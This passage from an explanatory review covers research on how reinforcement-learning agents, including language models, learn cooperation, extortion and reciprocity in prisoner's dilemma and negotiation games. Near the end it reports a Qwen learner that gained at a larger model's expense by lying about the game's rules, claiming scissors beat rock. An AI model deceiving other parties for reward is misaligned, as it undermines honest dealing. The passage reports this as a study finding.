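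The exponential arises because the table needs entries for every pair of policies. If each of the five probabilities in a memory-one policy can take 11 values, there are 11⁵, or about 161,000, possible policies and about 26 billion pairs. Fung and colleagues found the same exponential growth in experiments with Matching Pennies. A neural network can treat similar policies alike, so it may need far fewer samples. The proof covers only agents that shape an independent learner, not two M-FOS agents trained together.

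Training also requires a co-player that starts learning from scratch in every lifetime. A simulator can provide this, but a real competitor's learning happens only once. The agent therefore has to train on simulated co-players, and what it learns may not carry over if the real one learns differently. Khan and colleagues found that SHAPER kept its advantage when they continued lifetimes until the rewards settled. In the Coin Game, this took 5,000 episodes, and the learner still had not escaped exploitation. However, the learners in these tests used the same learning rule as those in training.

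M-FOS and SHAPER also assume a fixed division between fast and slow learners. An independent learner changes its policy after every episode, while the shaping agent's network changes only after whole lifetimes. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that cooperation does not require this division. Their agents use memory to adapt to a co-player within an episode, while training slowly changes their networks, so each agent is both a fast and a slow learner. The researchers report that such agents learn to cooperate when they train with a varied mix of partners.

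## Training against a mixture of partners

M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with each other after a curriculum that started with independent learners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) argue that anticipatory learners need independent learners among their training partners. An agent has a reason to reward cooperation when some partners are easy to steer, and to accept a fair share when others are as capable as it is. Their experiments use a new training method, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients).

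### Steering a co-player that learns from many games

The outcome of a single game depends heavily on chance, so an independent learner usually plays a batch of games in parallel and makes one update from all of them. This makes it hard for another agent to work out which of its moves influenced the learner. With 16 games in a batch, the moves in any one game contribute only about a sixteenth of the update, but the update then changes how the learner plays in all 16.

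COALA-PG is a policy-gradient method that takes both effects into account. With B games in a batch, it credits a move in game b with

(1/B) × (reward in the rest of this episode in game b + reward in all later episodes in all B games)

and makes moves with more credit more likely. Rewards from the other games in the current episode do not appear in the formula, because the move cannot affect them until the learner updates.

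Suppose that cooperating once costs the agent 1 point in the current episode but, through the learner's next update, raises its later reward by 0.1 in each of 16 games. The agent gains 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 points overall, or 0.0375 per game. Three methods of estimating the gradient credit the move as follows:

| Method | Current episode | Later episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **COALA-PG** | −1/16 | 0.1 | 0.0375 |
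| **M-FOS** | −1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| **Each game separately** | −1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

M-FOS averages later rewards over the batch but counts the immediate loss in full. A method that treats each game separately leaves out the gains in the other 15 games. Both therefore make a worthwhile move less likely, and the error grows with batch size.

Meulemans and colleagues took the M-FOS formula from Lu and colleagues' published code. The formula does not contradict the cooperation Lu and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma, where they calculated returns exactly instead of estimating them from batches.

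Meulemans and colleagues prove that COALA-PG is unbiased when co-players are independent learners, meaning that its estimates equal the true gradient on average. When two COALA-PG agents meet, neither updates between episodes, so the parallel games do not affect each other and an ordinary policy gradient is correct.

Like SHAPER, a COALA-PG agent is a single recurrent network that remembers earlier episodes and does not need access to the co-player's policy, rewards or learning rule. But it learns from gradients instead of random changes to its network.

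### Three sets of training partners

Meulemans and colleagues first tested COALA-PG in a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Each lifetime had 20 episodes of 10 rounds. In the mixture, three quarters of an agent's partners were independent learners and the rest were other COALA-PG agents. The agent had to infer which kind it was facing from how its partner played.

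They also used CleanUp-lite, the two-player version of Clean Up. The results were:

| Training partners | Prisoner's dilemma | CleanUp-lite |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent learners only** | Extorts them | Leaves most of the cleaning to them |
| **COALA-PG agents only** | Mutual defection | Not reported |
| **Mixture** | COALA-PG agents cooperate with each other | COALA-PG agents share the cleaning more evenly |

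In the prisoner's dilemma, COALA-PG agents that trained only with independent learners encouraged them to cooperate early in a lifetime and exploited them towards the end. M-FOS agents with the same network defected from the start and earned less. M-FOS agents also ended up defecting against each other in the mixture. But when an M-FOS agent trained with COALA-PG agents and independent learners, it learned to cooperate with the COALA-PG agents, and both earned about 0.85 per round.

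In CleanUp-lite, independent learners fired their beams less often when they played with a COALA-PG agent. They did more than their share of the cleaning but earned more than with agents trained by the other methods. COALA-PG agents trained in the mixture fired less and earned more with each other than M-FOS agents did.

The CleanUp-lite results do not show that the mixture was necessary, because Meulemans and colleagues did not compare it with a group made up only of COALA-PG agents. The results are also weak evidence of reciprocity. Two agents can divide the cleaning evenly even if neither would stop when the other did, and the researchers did not pair their agents with one that never cleaned.

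All these experiments used five runs. Lee and colleagues included a version of COALA-PG in their prisoner's dilemma tournament, where it scored lowest of nine methods. However, they had rebuilt it to train only against independent learners, so its score provides little evidence about training against a mixture.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

To find out why the mixture works, Meulemans and colleagues turned to memory-one policies, for which they could calculate the gradients exactly.

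An agent trained only against independent learners became an extorter, even if it almost always defected at first. The resulting policies were much closer to Press and Dyson's extortionate policies than randomly chosen policies were.

When two of these extorters then trained against each other, both became cooperative. A worked example shows how this can begin. With these payoffs, an extorter that claims three times its co-player's surplus can cooperate with probability 6/7 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the co-player alone defected, 5/14 after it alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Two copies of this policy end up in permanent mutual defection and earn 0. Suppose that one or both start cooperating after half of all rounds of mutual defection. Their average rewards over a long game are then, the row player's first:

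| | Co-player holds out | Co-player concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds out** | 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| **Concedes** | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.63, 0.63 |

Conceding to an extorter that holds out raises a player's reward from 0 to 0.25. The extorter gains three times as much, but a player that cares only about its own reward will still concede. If both concede, each earns 0.63.

The table also shows how the process could go wrong, because once one player has conceded, the other earns more by holding out (0.75) than by conceding too (0.63), as in Chicken. Two similar agents that learn at the same speed may concede together, but the example doesn't guarantee it. But the example changes only one of the five probabilities, whereas the agents in the experiment could adjust all of them.

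Independent learners in the mixture make it profitable to reward cooperation, which draws the agent away from constant defection. Other anticipatory learners do not give in to extortion during a lifetime, so the agent is also pushed towards fairer terms. If all the partners are anticipatory learners, no agent sees another learn, so none discovers that its own behaviour could make a partner more cooperative.

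When agents train against the mixture, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Agents that started with a 1 per cent chance of cooperating in any situation still learned to cooperate. They first became more likely to cooperate after rounds in which they had exploited a cooperator, and this change rewards an independent learner for cooperating. They learned to cooperate in the opening round only later.

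Mutual tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in the mixture either, because an agent can get an independent learner to cooperate sooner by departing from strict tit-for-tat. Agents that started with tit-for-tat did depart from it, but they still cooperated fully with each other.

### A test on LOLA

The same explanation accounts for the puzzling finding that LOLA agents can do worse when they look further ahead. LOLA agents can look ahead over several of a co-player's updates instead of one. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of these agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead but earned little when they looked 20 ahead.

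A LOLA agent simulates an independent learner that starts with the co-player's current policy. After a few simulated updates, the learner still plays much like the real co-player, so the agent faces a partner that can be influenced but also resists extortion. After 20 updates, the simulated learner gives in to extortion, which leaves the agent with only an incentive to extort.

Two further experiments support this account. Meulemans and colleagues took a policy from the agents that looked 20 updates ahead and trained a new independent learner against it. The policy extorted the learner, so the agents had not become constant defectors. They then restored the missing pressure by adding the ordinary gradient against the real co-player to LOLA's update, and the agents' rewards rose. The second experiment is some of the best evidence for the explanation because it changes one of the two pressures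 directly, although the researchers chose a different weight for the added gradient at each look-ahead length.

### Random partners instead of independent learners

Weis and colleagues, from the same group at Google, dropped the independent learners from the mixture. Their agents play 100-round games with the same payoffs. Each agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one policy with five cooperation probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent gets no label for its partner, but its recurrent network can use the full history of the game so far.

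Random partners make it worthwhile to adapt during a game, because the best reply differs from partner to partner. For example, a partner might respond only to the agent's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. Steady cooperation then earns the agent 2p − 1 per round and steady defection earns it 2q, so cooperation is better only if p exceeds q by more than 1/2, which is true of one such partner in eight. Always defecting would be the better choice against most of these partners, but it would earn less than cooperating against the rest.

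Each agent now learns quickly through in-context learning, which takes place in its own memory without any change to its network. This fills the role of the fast learning that COALA-PG exploited in independent learners.

Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method closely related to the A3C method used in the earlier Harvest and Clean Up experiments. A2C agents are independent learners.

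Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which Weis and colleagues introduce, trains a network to predict the agent's next observation, reward and move. Before each real move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds, including its partner's responses. It then plays move a with a probability proportional to

p(a) exp(βQ(a))

where p(a) is the network's predicted probability of that move, Q(a) is the average simulated reward after it, and β is 0.01. If the network predicts a 50 per cent chance of cooperating, and cooperating earns 10 points more than defecting over the simulated rounds, the agent cooperates with probability 0.525.

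Such small shifts accumulate over repeated retraining. Weis and colleagues first trained the network on 200,000 games between random memory-one policies. They then retrained it in 30 phases, each time adding 20,000 new games to the earlier ones, so the network came to predict the improved behaviour and the agent improved on it again.

Over 10 runs, both A2C and PPI agents learned to cooperate with other learning agents. Weis and colleagues then made two changes separately:

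- They told the agent at the start of each game which kind of partner it had, and gave it the exact cooperation probabilities of any random partner.
- They removed the random partners, so that each agent trained only with one other learning agent.

After either change, both kinds of agent ended up in mutual defection.

### Testing the mechanism one step at a time

Weis and colleagues also tested each step of the proposed mechanism separately, mainly with PPI agents.

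In the first experiment, an agent trained only against random policies. When paired with particular fixed policies, it found the best reply to each within a single game, which confirms that random partners can teach an agent to adapt.

They then froze this agent's network and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt during a game, and the new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the reward. However, the PPI extorter earned only about 0.9 per round, more than it would have earned from mutual defection but less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

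An A2C extorter did better against a frozen A2C agent, earning about 1.25 per round, compared with the 1.29 that the extorter in the worked example would earn against a player that always cooperated. The A2C agent's rewards followed an irregular pattern during the game, and Weis and colleagues suspect it had learned a complex strategy suited to that opponent.

Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other. The PPI agents became more cooperative, both during each game and over training. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute these relapses to unstable training. The worked example suggests that holding out against a partner that has already conceded could also contribute.

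These staged experiments show that extortion can lead to cooperation, but not that it does so when agents train with the full mixture from the start. Weis and colleagues therefore examined games from partway through the mixed training. Both A2C and PPI agents tried to extort other learning agents early in a game, and cooperation rose later, as expected if extortion leads to cooperation.

### Do the ablations isolate inference?

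Weis and colleagues conclude from the two changes to the training set-up that cooperation depends on agents having to infer who their partner is, but each change also removed something else.

Labelling the partners removes the need for inference, but it also lets the agent learn separate policies for random partners and learning partners. Without labels, what it learns from the occasional random partner that rewards cooperation also affects how it treats other learners. Cooperation could spread this way even if no agent practised extortion. Labelling partners only as "random" or "learner" would help separate these explanations, because the agent would still have to infer each random partner's policy but could treat learners differently from the first move.

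Removing the random partners takes away both the variety that makes adaptation useful and the partners that directly reward cooperation. One could test which matters by keeping a varied set of random partners but leaving out those that directly reward cooperation.

When Weis and colleagues removed the random partners from PPI's training, they also replaced the games used for its initial training with sequences of random moves. The network therefore started without ever having seen one player respond to another, which alone might have prevented cooperation. A2C had no initial training and still ended in defection without random partners, so its result is clearer evidence that they matter.

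### Reciprocity or balanced extortion?

A strict extorter must sometimes defect after mutual cooperation to get more than its co-player, as the policy in the worked example does one time in seven. Two agents that cooperate in nearly every round have therefore stopped extorting each other, even if extortion led them to cooperate.

It is harder to tell whether the agents would retaliate. They do not cooperate unconditionally, since agents from partway through the mixed training mostly defected against random partners that did not behave like tit-for-tat.

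A more direct test would force one of two cooperating agents to defect and record the other's response, but Weis and colleagues did not do this. Their theoretical analysis of PPI gives a reason to run such a test. They prove that, under certain assumptions, PPI has resting points where each agent's network predicts the games as well as it can. But the predictions need to be right only about situations that arise, so two agents that never defect against each other could keep cooperating because each expects a punishment that the other would not carry out. The proof also does not show that the resting points are cooperative.

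Playing with random partners makes such mistaken beliefs less likely, because the agent regularly sees what happens after a defection. But a trained agent may respond to defection differently than a random policy does.

### One game with a fixed length

Because each game has a known last round, both players have a reason to defect throughout. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough for networks as small as theirs to behave as if the game had no end. This is plausible, but the argument depends on the networks being small, which undermines the suggestion that the approach will scale to much larger ones. A more capable network might learn to count the rounds and defect near the end, and its partners could learn to defect earlier in response. Ending each game at a random point would remove this problem.

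Useful random partners are also unusually easy to generate in the prisoner's dilemma. Five random numbers define a memory-one policy, and a useful minority of these policies reward cooperation. In Clean Up, networks with random weights would mostly wander about, and hardly any would clean in response to another agent's cleaning. Designers would have to train or program suitable partners, which could mean building reciprocity into some of them.

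The game also has only two players with identical payoffs, so agents built to reciprocate avoid two problems they face elsewhere: punishment that also harms cooperative neighbours, and disagreement over what split is fair.

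## Groups that form teams or choose partners

In a two-player game, an agent that stops cooperating punishes only the co-player that defected. In a larger group, as in Clean Up, it also harms the agents that cooperated. Morri and colleagues restrict their method to two players for this reason.

### Why punishment misses its target

Suppose that four agents share a river. Cleaning it costs an agent 1 and brings every agent, including the cleaner, a benefit of 0.5. Their rewards depend on how many of them clean:

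| Agents cleaning | Reward for each cleaner | Reward for each agent that does not clean |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 1 | – |
| **3** | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **2** | 0 | 1 |
| **1** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

When all four agents clean, each earns a reward of 1. An agent that stops cleaning raises its own reward to 1.5. If one other agent then stops in retaliation, the free-rider's reward falls back to 1, the same as under full cooperation, and the two remaining cleaners get 0. The free-rider is worse off than under full cooperation only if a second agent also retaliates, which leaves the last cleaner with a reward of −0.5.

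It may also be unclear who defected. An agent that sees the river getting dirtier may not know who stopped cleaning, or whether that agent stopped in protest or to save effort. One retaliation can then set off another, as with two amTFT agents after a mistake, until nobody cleans.

### Randomized social preferences

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, left the games unchanged and varied what the agents wanted during training. The method, RUSP, sets new preferences at the start of each training episode:

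1. It divides the agents into groups at random. Three agents are equally likely to form one group of three, a pair and a single agent, or three single agents.
2. Within each group, it draws each agent's weight on every member, including itself, from between 0 and 1. It then scales the weights so that each agent's weights add up to 1. Weights on agents outside the group are 0.
3. It replaces each agent's reward with a weighted sum of everyone's rewards.

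If rⱼ is agent j's reward in the game and Tᵢⱼ is agent i's weight on agent j, agent i's training reward is

rᵢ′ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ rⱼ

Baker's prisoner's dilemma pays 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2. Suppose that A and B form a group and C is alone. A draws weights of 0.3 on itself and 0.2 on B, which scale to 0.6 and 0.4, and B draws 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on A. A now cooperates with B, B defects, and C sits out:

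| Agent | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Reward in the game | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −2 | 0.4 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 4 | 3.4 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A does better by cooperating, even with a defector, because mutual defection would give it 0, while B does better by defecting because mutual cooperation would give it only 2. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its co-player's by 4, so an agent gains by cooperating in a single round if its weight on the co-player exceeds 1/3. In a group of two, this happens three times out of four.

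The agents see these weights only with random noise added, and the amount of noise varies by agent and by weight. Each agent knows how noisy its own information is but not what the others have seen. B might read A's weight on B as −0.1 when it is really 0.4, and would then learn more from watching how A plays.

In testing, each agent values only its own reward and sees this without noise. Training includes episodes in which every agent is selfish, so the test is not entirely new to them. Uncertainty about other agents' preferences could still make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish agent. As Baker notes, David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that players often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length if each thinks the other might prefer cooperation.

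### Reciprocity with two and three agents

In ten runs with two agents, ordinary selfish learners ended up always defecting, while RUSP agents learned to cooperate with copies of themselves. RUSP agents also defected more against a scripted defector than against a scripted cooperator, so their cooperation was at least partly conditional. Each training round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, so the agents had no fixed final round to exploit.

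Baker then changed what the agents knew about the weights:

| Information in training | With a copy | With a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate noise, separate noise levels** | Cooperates | Retaliates |
| **Separate noise, same noise level** | Cooperates | Often keeps cooperating |
| **Same noise for both agents** | Defects | Defects |

The noise therefore has to leave the agents with different information, because when both see the same thing, each has less to learn from the other's moves.

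Reciprocity never emerged when group members shared rewards almost equally and knew the weights exactly. Without watching its co-player, an agent in such a group could always cooperate, and an agent on its own could always defect. In this comparison, Baker counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least once more in ten rounds against a defector than against a cooperator. Tit-for-tat would defect nine more times, so some policies that met this threshold may have reciprocated only weakly.

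With three agents, two play in each round while the third watches. This allows indirect reciprocity, in which an agent responds to how its co-player has treated others. Baker kept one agent out until the last round, then paired it with a scripted player it had watched but never played. RUSP agents defected more often against scripted defectors than against scripted cooperators. Neither selfish learners nor RUSP agents trained without noise learned to do this.

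A harder test checked whether an agent would stay loyal to a partner. The agent first played with another RUSP agent, then watched that agent play a defector, and finally played both. A loyal agent should cooperate with its earlier partner even if that partner has just retaliated against the defector. In some runs, agents cooperated up to 60 per cent more with the earlier partner, but only if training had included both noise and frequent games against older versions of the agents.

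### Learned teams

In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. An agent whose choice is not returned gets −2, and the agent it chose gets 1. Sitting out earns 0. Selfish learners formed no teams and earned 0, while RUSP agents formed pairs that often lasted for the whole episode. Pairs were more stable when training involved more uncertainty, and less stable when every agent always gave some weight to every other agent's reward.

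Baker describes the temptation to abandon a partner as a prisoner's dilemma. If Alice leaves Bob for Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, Alice gets 3 instead of 2, and Bob gets −2. But if Eve has already chosen Alice, Alice also gets 3 by staying with Bob, assuming the rewards are summed, so she gains nothing by leaving. Lasting pairs are therefore good evidence that agents can coordinate, but weaker evidence that they resist the temptation to leave a partner.

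In Oasis, a physics simulation, three agents compete for food and can attack each other. Each step, every agent loses 1 point of health, and the food restores between 2.1 and 2.7 points in total, enough for only two agents. Agents receive a reward of 1 for each step they survive and −100 if they die, and they return 100 steps after dying.

Deaths were spread fairly evenly among selfish learners. RUSP agents died less often and earned more reward, and one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode. This suggests that the other two had formed a team, though the death counts do not show whether either would keep supporting an injured partner. Pairs trained as a fixed team earned still more. RUSP needed millions of episodes to reach these results.

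Baker also tested RUSP in Harvest and Cleanup, where independent learners usually fail to protect the shared resource. RUSP groups reached high collective rewards with or without noise. Since noise was important for learning to reciprocate in the prisoner's dilemma, these agents may have learned restraint or cleaning regardless of what others did.

### Choosing whom to play

Agents can avoid a defector instead of punishing it. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained populations of independent deep Q-learners, with 20 agents in the examples they show. In each round, every agent sees what each of the others did in its last game and chooses a partner, which cannot refuse. The pair then plays one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects,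 it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each agent learns whom to choose with one network and how to play with another.

With random pairing, the agents always defected. With partner choice, the population changed in stages over 14 runs:

| Episode | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Up to about 2,500** | Agents learned to defect |
| **From about 2,500** | They chose partners that had just cooperated, and exploited them |
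| **From about 5,000** | More agents retaliated, and exploitation fell |
| **About 10,000** | Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome |
| **From about 15,000** | Most games ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents played tit-for-tat |

This version of tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, whoever that move was against, so it is a form of indirect reciprocity. An agent that defects to punish a defector has a defection on its own record, so others are less likely to choose it. Unconditional cooperators avoided this problem and earned the most, although they relied on tit-for-tat agents to restrain defectors.

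Exclusion punishes defectors without harming bystanders. Suppose that nearly everyone cooperates and that one other agent chooses each cooperator per round. Each cooperator then plays two games, including the one it starts, and earns 6. Nobody chooses a known defector, so it plays only the game it starts, earning 1 if its partner retaliates and 4 if its partner cooperates unconditionally. Losing one game is enough to make constant defection a bad choice. But Anastassacos and colleagues did not test exclusion without retaliation, and they believe that cooperation needed both.

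When the agents explored too little, the population did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. More exploration moved the population through the stages faster, but it cooperated less at the end.

### How much agents need to know about each other

The assumption that agents have access to public records is a strong one. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) tested 30 agents that remembered only the last move each other agent had made against them. The share of games in which both agents cooperated stayed below 20 per cent, but it rose above 40 per cent when the agent chosen as a partner also used the game to update its own partner choices.

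They then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember both moves. This raised mutual cooperation above 90 per cent, averaged over 20 runs. Tit-for-tat again became the most common policy, followed by unconditional cooperation.

Agents without observers tended to return to partners they already knew, choosing an average of 1.5 different partners per episode, compared with 4.26 when observers were present. This made them vulnerable when a familiar partner began to defect. Observers told agents about others they had not played with, which made it easier to switch partners and helped tit-for-tat agents find them.

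More information can also help defectors. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, let 32 agents choose partners and varied what they could see. When agents could identify each other as well as see each other's last move, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent of games. Son and colleagues explain that a defector only has to learn to exploit the partner it chooses, while a popular cooperator has to learn to respond to many different agents. When agents could see five or ten past moves, they relied less on identity, and mutual cooperation exceeded 50 per cent.

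Without identities, the length of the record did not significantly affect the final level of cooperation, but longer records delayed cooperation. They helped defectors tell unconditional cooperators from retaliators, whose records contain more defections.

### Varied motives, retaliation and exit

The methods supply different things that selfish learners lack:

| Set-up | What it adds | What a defector faces |
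|---|---|---|
| **Baker** | Varied and uncertain motives in training | Retaliation, or exclusion from a team |
| **Anastassacos and colleagues** | Partner choice and public records | Fewer games, and retaliation in those it starts |
| **Leung and colleagues** | Partner choice and occasional observers | The same, once others have learned of its defection |

RUSP changes the agents' rewards during training but needs no new rules in the game. Partner choice does not change the rewards, so it gives clearer evidence of what selfish agents can learn, but it requires a game where agents can avoid each other.

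In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, agents can also easily target retaliation, because every game has only two players even when the population is large. An agent that defects against one partner does not directly lower anyone else's reward. In the river example, choosing a different partner would not help, since everyone benefits from the clean water. Agents would need some way to exclude free-riders from the benefits or punish them individually.

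### Results in larger groups

Baker used groups of two, three and five in different games, so the results do not show how group size affects RUSP. Baker expects that working out which actions led to which rewards will become harder as groups grow, and suggests adding agents gradually.

When Leung and colleagues increased the population from 20 to 50, cooperation fell slightly, to about 85 per cent. Adding a second observer to each game brought it back above 90 per cent. With one observer per game, each agent sees about two extra moves per round whatever the population size, so in a larger population its information about any particular agent is more often out of date.

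With random pairing, the number of possible partners can matter more than the size of the population. Son and colleagues placed 32 agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. In random networks with more than about six neighbours per agent, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Defection also increased when the researchers kept the average at four neighbours but rewired the links to shorten the paths between agents. The researchers think shorter paths let defection spread faster, though rewiring also breaks up clusters of agents that share neighbours.

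Opponent shaping also becomes less reliable as groups grow. In *Leading the Pack* (2023), agents trained with SHAPER, an opponent-shaping method, exploited their co-players in every three-player game but had mixed success with more players. Two SHAPER agents coordinated in a three-player game where only one player could defect, but failed with more players or more SHAPER agents.

A larger group does not always make cooperation harder to discover. In one of these games, the best outcome required three cooperators with either four or five players. If each agent cooperated at random half the time, at least three would cooperate in 31 per cent of rounds with four players and 50 per cent with five.

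## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the networks in the experiments so far started with random weights and had to learn everything about cooperation from the game, whereas a language model starts with weights trained on human writing, which includes plenty about fairness, bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma itself. Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play the repeated prisoner's dilemma from written instructions, without further training, and found that it defected for the rest of the game after a single defection by its co-player. The experiments below use the rewards from the game to update a model's weights.

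### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself and learned only from its own reward, so it was an independent learner. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones.

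The first of their three games was the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. They removed its name from the instructions and labelled the moves A and B.

The second, Split No-Comm, is a text version of the negotiation game that Duque and colleagues used, with the same rule for sharing items when the claims exceed the supply. Two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents can see all the values. A cooperator claims all ten items when only it values them highly, none when only its co-player does, and five when both value them equally. A greedy agent claims everything. The rules imply these average rewards per round, the row player's first:

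| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 127.5, 127.5 | 68.3, 141.7 |
| **Be greedy** | 141.7, 68.3 | 82.5, 82.5 |

This is a mild prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat would deter greed at any discount factor above about 0.24, compared with 2/3 for the standard payoffs.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two then divide ten coins, each worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages before claiming coins. Both hands and both claims become public before the next round, so an agent can find out if its co-player lied. Two honest cooperators average 50 each per round, and two greedy agents average 27.5 each.

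Every model family ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models initially earned more than they would have from mutual defection, but lost this advantage during training. In the other two games, Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma models became greedy directly. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other honestly which hand they held and then both claimed all the coins. The initial cooperation did not last because neither agent had learned to make its own cooperation depend on the other's.

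### Adapting Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, the method by Duque and colleagues that favours helping a co-player after good results and harming it after bad ones. The method needs an estimate of each move's advantage. This estimate commonly comes from a network trained to predict future reward, but such networks are often unreliable in language-model training.

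Instead, the researchers ran several games from the same random seed, so that the agents faced the same item values or hands in each, and compared the returns. The advantage of a turn is the discounted return from that turn onwards, minus the average return from the same turn in the other games. If four games have returns of 30, 20, 20 and 10 from a given turn, that turn in the first game has an advantage of 30 − 16.7 = 13.3. The shaping term then adjusts this figure, and every word the agent wrote in that turn gets the same credit.

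The agent also played about half its games against earlier versions of itself. The strength of the shaping term needed tuning for each game. Agents became greedy if it was too weak, and if it was too strong, they could increase the term by making choices that hurt themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

After training, the average rewards per round over eight runs were as follows, the trained agent's first:

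| Partner | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy of itself** | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| **Cooperator** | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| **Greedy agent** | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

The trained agents lost little to greedy partners, while unconditional cooperators did much worse, earning 68.3 in Split No-Comm and 17.5 in Trust-and-Split. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to a partner that always defected.

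The averages cover all eight runs in each negotiation game, including two that ended in greed. If those two runs scored exactly what greedy agents score, the other six averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, close to full cooperation. The greedy runs also account for some of the exploitation of cooperators, but not all of it. Under the same assumption, the successful agents in Split No-Comm earned about 131 against a cooperator that earned 114, whereas strict tit-for-tat would have given both players 127.5.

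Some of the failures may have had little to do with strategy. In the poor runs, the probabilities computed during training drifted away from those used to generate the text, and the agents stopped following the required answer format. With the same Trust-and-Split settings, all three runs of another model, Olmo3 7B, ended in malformed text. The positive results therefore come from a single model family.

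Removing one component at a time showed that the games made different demands. The table gives the average reward in self-play over three runs:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete method** | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| **No earlier versions as partners** | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| **No comparison within groups** | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| **No shaping term** | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

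Only the shaping term mattered in all three games. Practice against earlier versions made little difference without it.

### Learners trained to exploit a fixed partner

Piche and colleagues also trained new learners against fixed partners. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly, a Qwen learner began to gain at its partner's expense in Trust-and-Split after about 50 training steps. It sometimes did so by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, showed the same pattern.

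New learners trained against the Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate instead. This is some of the best evidence that these agents reciprocate, because the learners pursued only their own reward and would have had no reason to cooperate with a partner that rewarded greed. It does not rule out an exploitative strategy that training failed to find.

### Shaping another model's learning

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi gave one of two language models, the shaper, the longer time horizon that M-FOS and SHAPER agents have. Both players were copies of Gemma-2-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated its weights after every episode, and the shaper only after the whole trial.

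Gemma has no recurrent memory like SHAPER's, so Segura and colleagues put information about earlier episodes in the prompt. The shaper's prompt contains the rules, both players' last moves, and a count of every outcome so far in the trial, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The ordinary learner's prompt contains only the rules and the last moves. Counts keep the prompt short but leave out the order of events. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation followed by ten of mutual defection give the same counts as the reverse, even though the co-player stopped cooperating in one case and started in the other.

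The average rewards per round after training were:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper, ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| **Matching Pennies** | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's payoffs changed** | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

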